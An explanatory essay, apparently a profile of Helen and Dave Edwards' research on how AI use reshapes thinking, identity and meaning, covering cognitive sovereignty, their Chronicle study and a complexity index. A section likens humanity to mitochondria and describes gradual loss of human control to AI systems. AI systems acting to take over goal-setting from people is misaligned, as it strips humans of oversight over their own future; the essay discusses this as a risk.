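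- Blending affects thinking. People can no longer quite tell which ideas are theirs.
- Bonding affects identity. The tool starts to shape who they think they are.
- Bending affects meaning. Their sense of what matters, and of what they could become, begins to shift.

A novelist who works with a chatbot may forget which of them came up with the plot (blending), start to see herself as half of a writing team (bonding), or decide that originality matters less than she used to believe (bending). There are eight possible combinations of these changes, including none and all three.

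Edwards does not think any of the changes is bad in itself. She considers bending the most important because a shift in what matters to people affects what they notice and choose before they are aware of it. This is slightly at odds with the diagram, which shows the three axes as independent. If bending governs the other two, few people should show a lot of bending and little of the others. The Institute could check this by counting how many of the people it studies fall into each of the eight groups.

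The couple use technical terms as well as plain ones. "Symbolic plasticity", which they discussed in an interview with the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan, appears to be the technical term for bending. Vaidyanathan described it in *Beauty At Work* as the way AI can reshape the frameworks people use to understand the world.

### Cognitive sovereignty and *Stay Human*

Edwards argues that people should protect what she calls cognitive sovereignty, the ability to remain the author of one's own thinking while using AI. She also calls it human authorship, a term she finds warmer. She connects it with the "right to a future tense", the idea that predictive systems should not narrow a person's choices in advance. That phrase is best known from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

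Edwards's argument starts from cognitive offloading, which means using a tool such as a pencil, calculator or phone to save mental effort. She has no objection to this as long as people still decide what the work is for. But generative AI imitates thinking so well that people may let it make that decision too. She told Pondering AI that three things prevent this.

The first is awareness of how and why one is using AI. It often comes only after someone has published an embarrassing mistake or gone so far with a chatbot that they no longer know what they think. Edwards admits that this self-observation is "a devil to teach". She suggests starting with the role one has given the AI, such as framing a problem, collaborating on it or taking over a task completely.

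The second, agency, is the ability to choose, which is partly outside the user's control. An employer may forbid or require a tool, and Edwards complains that she cannot easily move the information ChatGPT has stored about her to Claude. She thinks people choose more actively when they keep in mind what is at stake.

She considers accountability to other people the most important of the three, since humans have never achieved much alone. She believes a mind with nobody to answer to cannot be its own author. For general audiences, she shortens the list to noticing, choosing and showing up. Product Impact Podcast's *Cognitive Sovereignty* turns the list into questions a company can ask about its staff, such as whether they can stand behind their work.

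All three parts appear in the Claude story, which Edwards tells in *Stay Human: Authoring Your Mind in the Age of AI*, a book free to anyone who registers. She lost awareness first, because she felt productive and didn't notice that she no longer understood her own material. She still had the power to stop, but nothing prompted her to use it until she became accountable to Dave by having to explain herself to him.

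Johnson took a practical test from the story, which is to try explaining the result of a productive stretch with AI to someone close to you. There is good psychology behind this, since people tend to think they understand everyday objects such as zips and toilets until somebody asks them to explain how they work. But the test is better at detecting poor understanding than lost authorship, because a student could learn an AI's argument thoroughly and explain it well without having thought of any of it.

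Product Impact Podcast's *What AI Does to Human Thinking* credits Edwards with introducing the concept of cognitive sovereignty, but the preprint *Cognitive Sovereignty: The Authorship Problem in AI-Assisted Thought* also presents it as a new idea. The preprint defines the term as the capacity to notice when something is displacing one's thinking, to stay connected to how one's beliefs form, and to tell real reasoning from the impression of having reasoned. The last part of this definition describes Edwards's session with Claude almost exactly. *How AI is rewiring the human brain* uses a similar term, "epistemic sovereignty", for the capacity to author knowledge independently.

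It is unclear who used the phrase first. The clearest difference is that Edwards includes accountability to others, whereas the preprint's definition covers only what happens in one person's head. Her version is more useful to an employer or teacher, who can ask for an explanation but cannot observe a belief being formed. However, it mixes taking responsibility for work with having thought it through, and a junior employee may take full responsibility for a report that she did not fully think through.

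Her three parts can also miss harm to a group. Edwards uses the term "median pull" for AI's tendency to make its users more alike. The evidence given on the podcast is a study in Nature, summarised there as finding that scientists who used AI published more but that their work became less diverse. Each of those scientists could have been aware, chosen freely and answered for the results, but a field can still suffer if thousands of people choose the same few problems because AI handles them well.

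### The Chronicle

Edwards's three dimensions came out of The Chronicle, the Institute's main research project, which she says took many years. According to the episode notes of Pondering AI, it is a longitudinal programme that tracks how people experience AI in their work and lives. Longitudinal research normally follows the same people, but Edwards did not say in the interview whether the Institute does this or gathers accounts from different people over time. Following the same people would provide much better evidence that AI had changed them.

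According to the description of a video clip from the podcast Beauty at Work, the sample was more than 1,000 interviews. Vaidyanathan, the host, did not repeat the figure in his notes to the full conversation, released in two parts in March 2026. He described the Institute's method as "story-based research", so some of the 1,000 may be stories that people wrote down or posted, rather than interviews in which a researcher could ask follow-up questions.

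The couple used AI heavily in the analysis, and Edwards called it "almost a CPU for the data". She probably meant that the software sorted the data while people interpreted it. She did not explain how they coded the interviews, that is, how they assigned each passage to a category such as "identity". Researchers usually have two people code the same passages separately and report how often they agree. A similar check matters even more when a language model does the coding, because it can produce tidy categories from almost any material. Edwards's own experience with Claude shows how convincing such categories can be.

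She put more emphasis on the human review, which took months. The reviewers and advisers included Barbara Tversky, Don Norman and Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University. Sloman was a good choice because he co-wrote *The Knowledge Illusion*, a book about how people mistake others' knowledge for their own. But Tversky had endorsed the couple's previous book, and Norman had endorsed their conference. Edwards mentioned no journal, and it sounds as though she and Dave chose the reviewers. In that case, the reviewers could improve the work but, unlike a journal's referees, could not reject it.

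According to Beauty at Work, the people who used AI most skilfully tended to strengthen their cognitive sovereignty, while those who only checked its output as right or wrong could lose touch with what they knew. The second claim is plausible, since airlines have long worried that pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot will lose some of their skill at flying by hand. If the same is true of AI, many companies are wrong to present "a human checks the result" as the safe way to automate skilled work.

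The first half may be partly true by definition. In the description, stronger sovereignty means remaining aware of one's choices and accountable for them. If the researchers also counted awareness and accountability as signs of skilled use, they were bound to find that skilled use and stronger sovereignty go together. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since people who already have good judgement may learn to use AI well. Interviews are a weak way to measure lost expertise, because people who no longer notice their mistakes cannot report them.

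An experiment could settle much of this in a way that more interviews by the Institute could not. One group of radiologists could mark AI readings of scans as right or wrong, while another wrote down their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. After six months, both groups would read new scans without AI, and the researchers would compare the results with those of a test taken before the experiment.

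Independent research on ordinary users gives some support to Edwards's worry about awareness. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life* describes a study of people who use chatbots in their daily lives. Many understood little about how AI works, and some believed in sentience or hidden control. One user, Julie, asks her chatbot what to cook while she is in the supermarket, then chats with it as she shops. This makes the chore easier and less lonely, though, and there is little reason to think she loses anything by it. The study did not test whether checking AI's work erodes expertise.

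### The Irreducible Complexity Index

The couple also built the Irreducible Complexity Index, a tool to help people work out which parts of a job to keep. According to Johnson, it rests on the idea that a language model works only with representations of what people do. An invoice loses nothing when it becomes data, but representations of some other work leave things out. Dave gave Pondering AI the example of a list of customers and their payments, which omits what a colleague said to one customer on the phone last week and how the customer reacted.

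This continues the couple's 2016 search for the jobs hardest to automate, and it has a similar weakness. What counts as irreducible depends partly on what people record. If the company transcribes its phone calls, the AI can read that conversation too. Other things depend less on records. Even with a perfect transcript, a patient may still want her doctor to be the person who gives her bad news.

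An index is also an odd tool for Edwards to favour. In *Real resilience comes from embracing things that can't be captured in data* (2026), an essay for a collection on human resilience, she warned that people start to serve their measurements. She feels accomplished when she closes the exercise rings on a device, for example, even though they only stand in for living well. A manager could treat an irreducibility score the same way, protecting the jobs that score highly and automating the rest without further thought. The index is safer for starting a conversation about a job than for ranking employees.

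### Intelligence and how people perceive it

In 2020 Edwards doubted that anyone wanted artificial general intelligence. She now says there is "pretty overwhelming evidence" that people have invented an intelligence, though a different kind from their own. She told Pondering AI that she feels awe at this, in the full sense of the word, including terror. She relies on biologists and computer scientists such as Michael Levin and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and on research that has found organised circuits inside language models.

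Kimberly Nevala, the programme's host, was not persuaded and suggested that a chatbot might only compile a compressed image of human intelligence. Dave answered that people feel threatened by the idea of a thinking machine. He said intelligence comes in many forms, including a sheepdog's, and that it is more useful to ask how something is intelligent than whether it is. Nevala said her own thinking was unsettled, but she objected to the habit of dismissing sceptics as frightened. Helen said she respected people's right to feel however they did about AI and had all the same feelings herself.

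Part of this disagreement is about definitions. *Cognition spaces* (2026) contrasts two views of cognition. On the continuous view, a bacterium following a chemical trail and a person reasoning differ mainly in degree and organisation. On the discontinuous view, cognition requires something specific, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols. Edwards takes the continuous view, which makes it fairly easy to count a language model as intelligent. Someone who holds the discontinuous view could accept every experiment she cites and still disagree with her.

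Edwards thinks her research holds up regardless of what AI is, because how people perceive it matters more. Julie's case fits this well, since she knows the chatbot isn't real and it still keeps her company. Edwards's further claim that people's experience of AI is more or less uncorrelated with whether they think it is intelligent is doubtful. Stephen Fleming, the neuroscientist who drew her attention to perception, co-wrote a study in which two-thirds of respondents thought that tools like ChatGPT were conscious to some degree. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), he and Clara Colombatto thought such beliefs could strengthen people's bonds with AI and increase their trust in it. If they are right, people's beliefs about AI change their experience of it.

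The nature of the AI also matters for questions outside her research. Studying users cannot show whether an AI has its own goals, which affects how far people can trust it unsupervised, or whether it has feelings, which affects how people should treat it.

### Ending up like mitochondria

Edwards worries most about who sets the goals. She expects people and AI to evolve together, and she says that in such partnerships, the partner that loses the ability to choose its own goals is the one that gets absorbed. Her example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy and descends from a free-living bacterium that another cell swallowed more than a billion years ago. It gradually lost most of its genes, many of them to the host's nucleus, and can no longer live alone.

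She argues that people could go the same way by accepting one convenient trade after another. They might first let AI draft an answer, then let it choose between answers, and eventually let it decide which questions are worth asking. Culture works against this, because people also need a purpose and want to matter to one another.

The comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bacterium, people can see what is happening to them and change their habits and laws within a few years. AI also depends on people for electricity and chips, so for now it looks more like the swallowed bacterium than the host. That could change if AI came to run much of the economy. The comparison also leaves out the companies that own the systems, which may be the first to benefit when users stop choosing for themselves.

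But the mitochondrion is a good choice in one respect, because it has done extremely well by biological standards, with vast numbers protected and fed inside almost every complex organism. Humanity could likewise be safe and rich while having no say in its own future, and ordinary measures of progress would show nothing wrong. This could happen without a hostile machine or a single disaster, so there might never be an obvious moment to resist. This argument brings Edwards much closer to researchers who worry about losing control of AI than she was in 2020, when she focused almost entirely on present harms.

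### What precaution costs

She defends acting early by saying that if AI systems turn out to be mere "stochastic parrots", machines that recombine text without understanding it, then "no harm, no foul". She wishes more people had taken the same approach when social media began.

In her own essay, Edwards recommends keeping one's own notes alongside an AI's, and one's own frameworks "even when AI provides better ones". She calls this inefficient and compares it to insurance. A doctor who followed this advice and used their own framework instead of a better one might harm a patient. Edwards also wants students to struggle with a problem before they get AI's help, and organisations to leave some decisions unoptimised.

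Suppose someone spends two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, keeping separate notes, and would lose 2,000 hours if they could no longer work without AI. The notes are worth keeping if they reduce the chance of losing that ability by more than 100 / 2,000, or 5 percentage points, a year. Edwards would put the loss much higher than 2,000 hours, because she says that people cannot rebuild these capacities once they have withered. That is too strong as a general rule, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but it may be true of students who never acquired the skill.

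Her case is also stronger than the "parrots" argument implies. If perception matters more than the machine's nature, people can become just as dependent on a system that understands nothing, and the dependence would be worse because the system's advice would be less reliable. Her precautions have benefits and drawbacks under either theory, so it makes sense to use them where losing a skill would be serious, as in medicine or in learning to write, but not for minor choices such as what to have for dinner.

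### Transhumanism and the AI companies

Edwards had said that humans and machines might create "something completely new" together, and Nevala warned that all this could sound like transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Edwards rejected the label ("I hate the T word") and replied that human values depend on limits, above all on death. A parent with one free hour has to choose between playing with a child and going for a run, and people discover what they care about by making such choices. She said that machines have no comparable limits and do not care what happens to the child.

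This answers the charge that she wants to escape the human condition. It is less convincing as an account of machines, because AI systems run on limited computing power and can pursue goals that people give them. She is more convincing on the practical point that a conversation with a chatbot has no natural end, so people easily lose track of why they started it. They can set a limit by deciding beforehand what they want and when they will stop.

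Edwards told Pondering AI that the big AI companies' story about the future is "pretty freaking scary" and that she does not think it is right, because people and the world are more complex than the story allows. Complexity is a reason to doubt any precise forecast, but it gives no particular reason to expect a better outcome, since a complex society can also fail in ways nobody predicted. She does take very seriously the danger that the companies' current AI product designs will become locked in before people have had a chance to ask for something else.

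Social media companies sold their users' attention, and Dave fears that this design might lead AI companies to sell the much more personal things people tell a chatbot about their health and hopes. He calls this a move from the attention economy to the "intimacy economy". When he mentioned advertising in free versions, Helen said "Thank you, OpenAI", and he added Meta. The couple want products made "for people, not from people", but somebody still has to pay for a free chatbot, and noticing and choosing will not protect users very well if the company earns more when they do neither.
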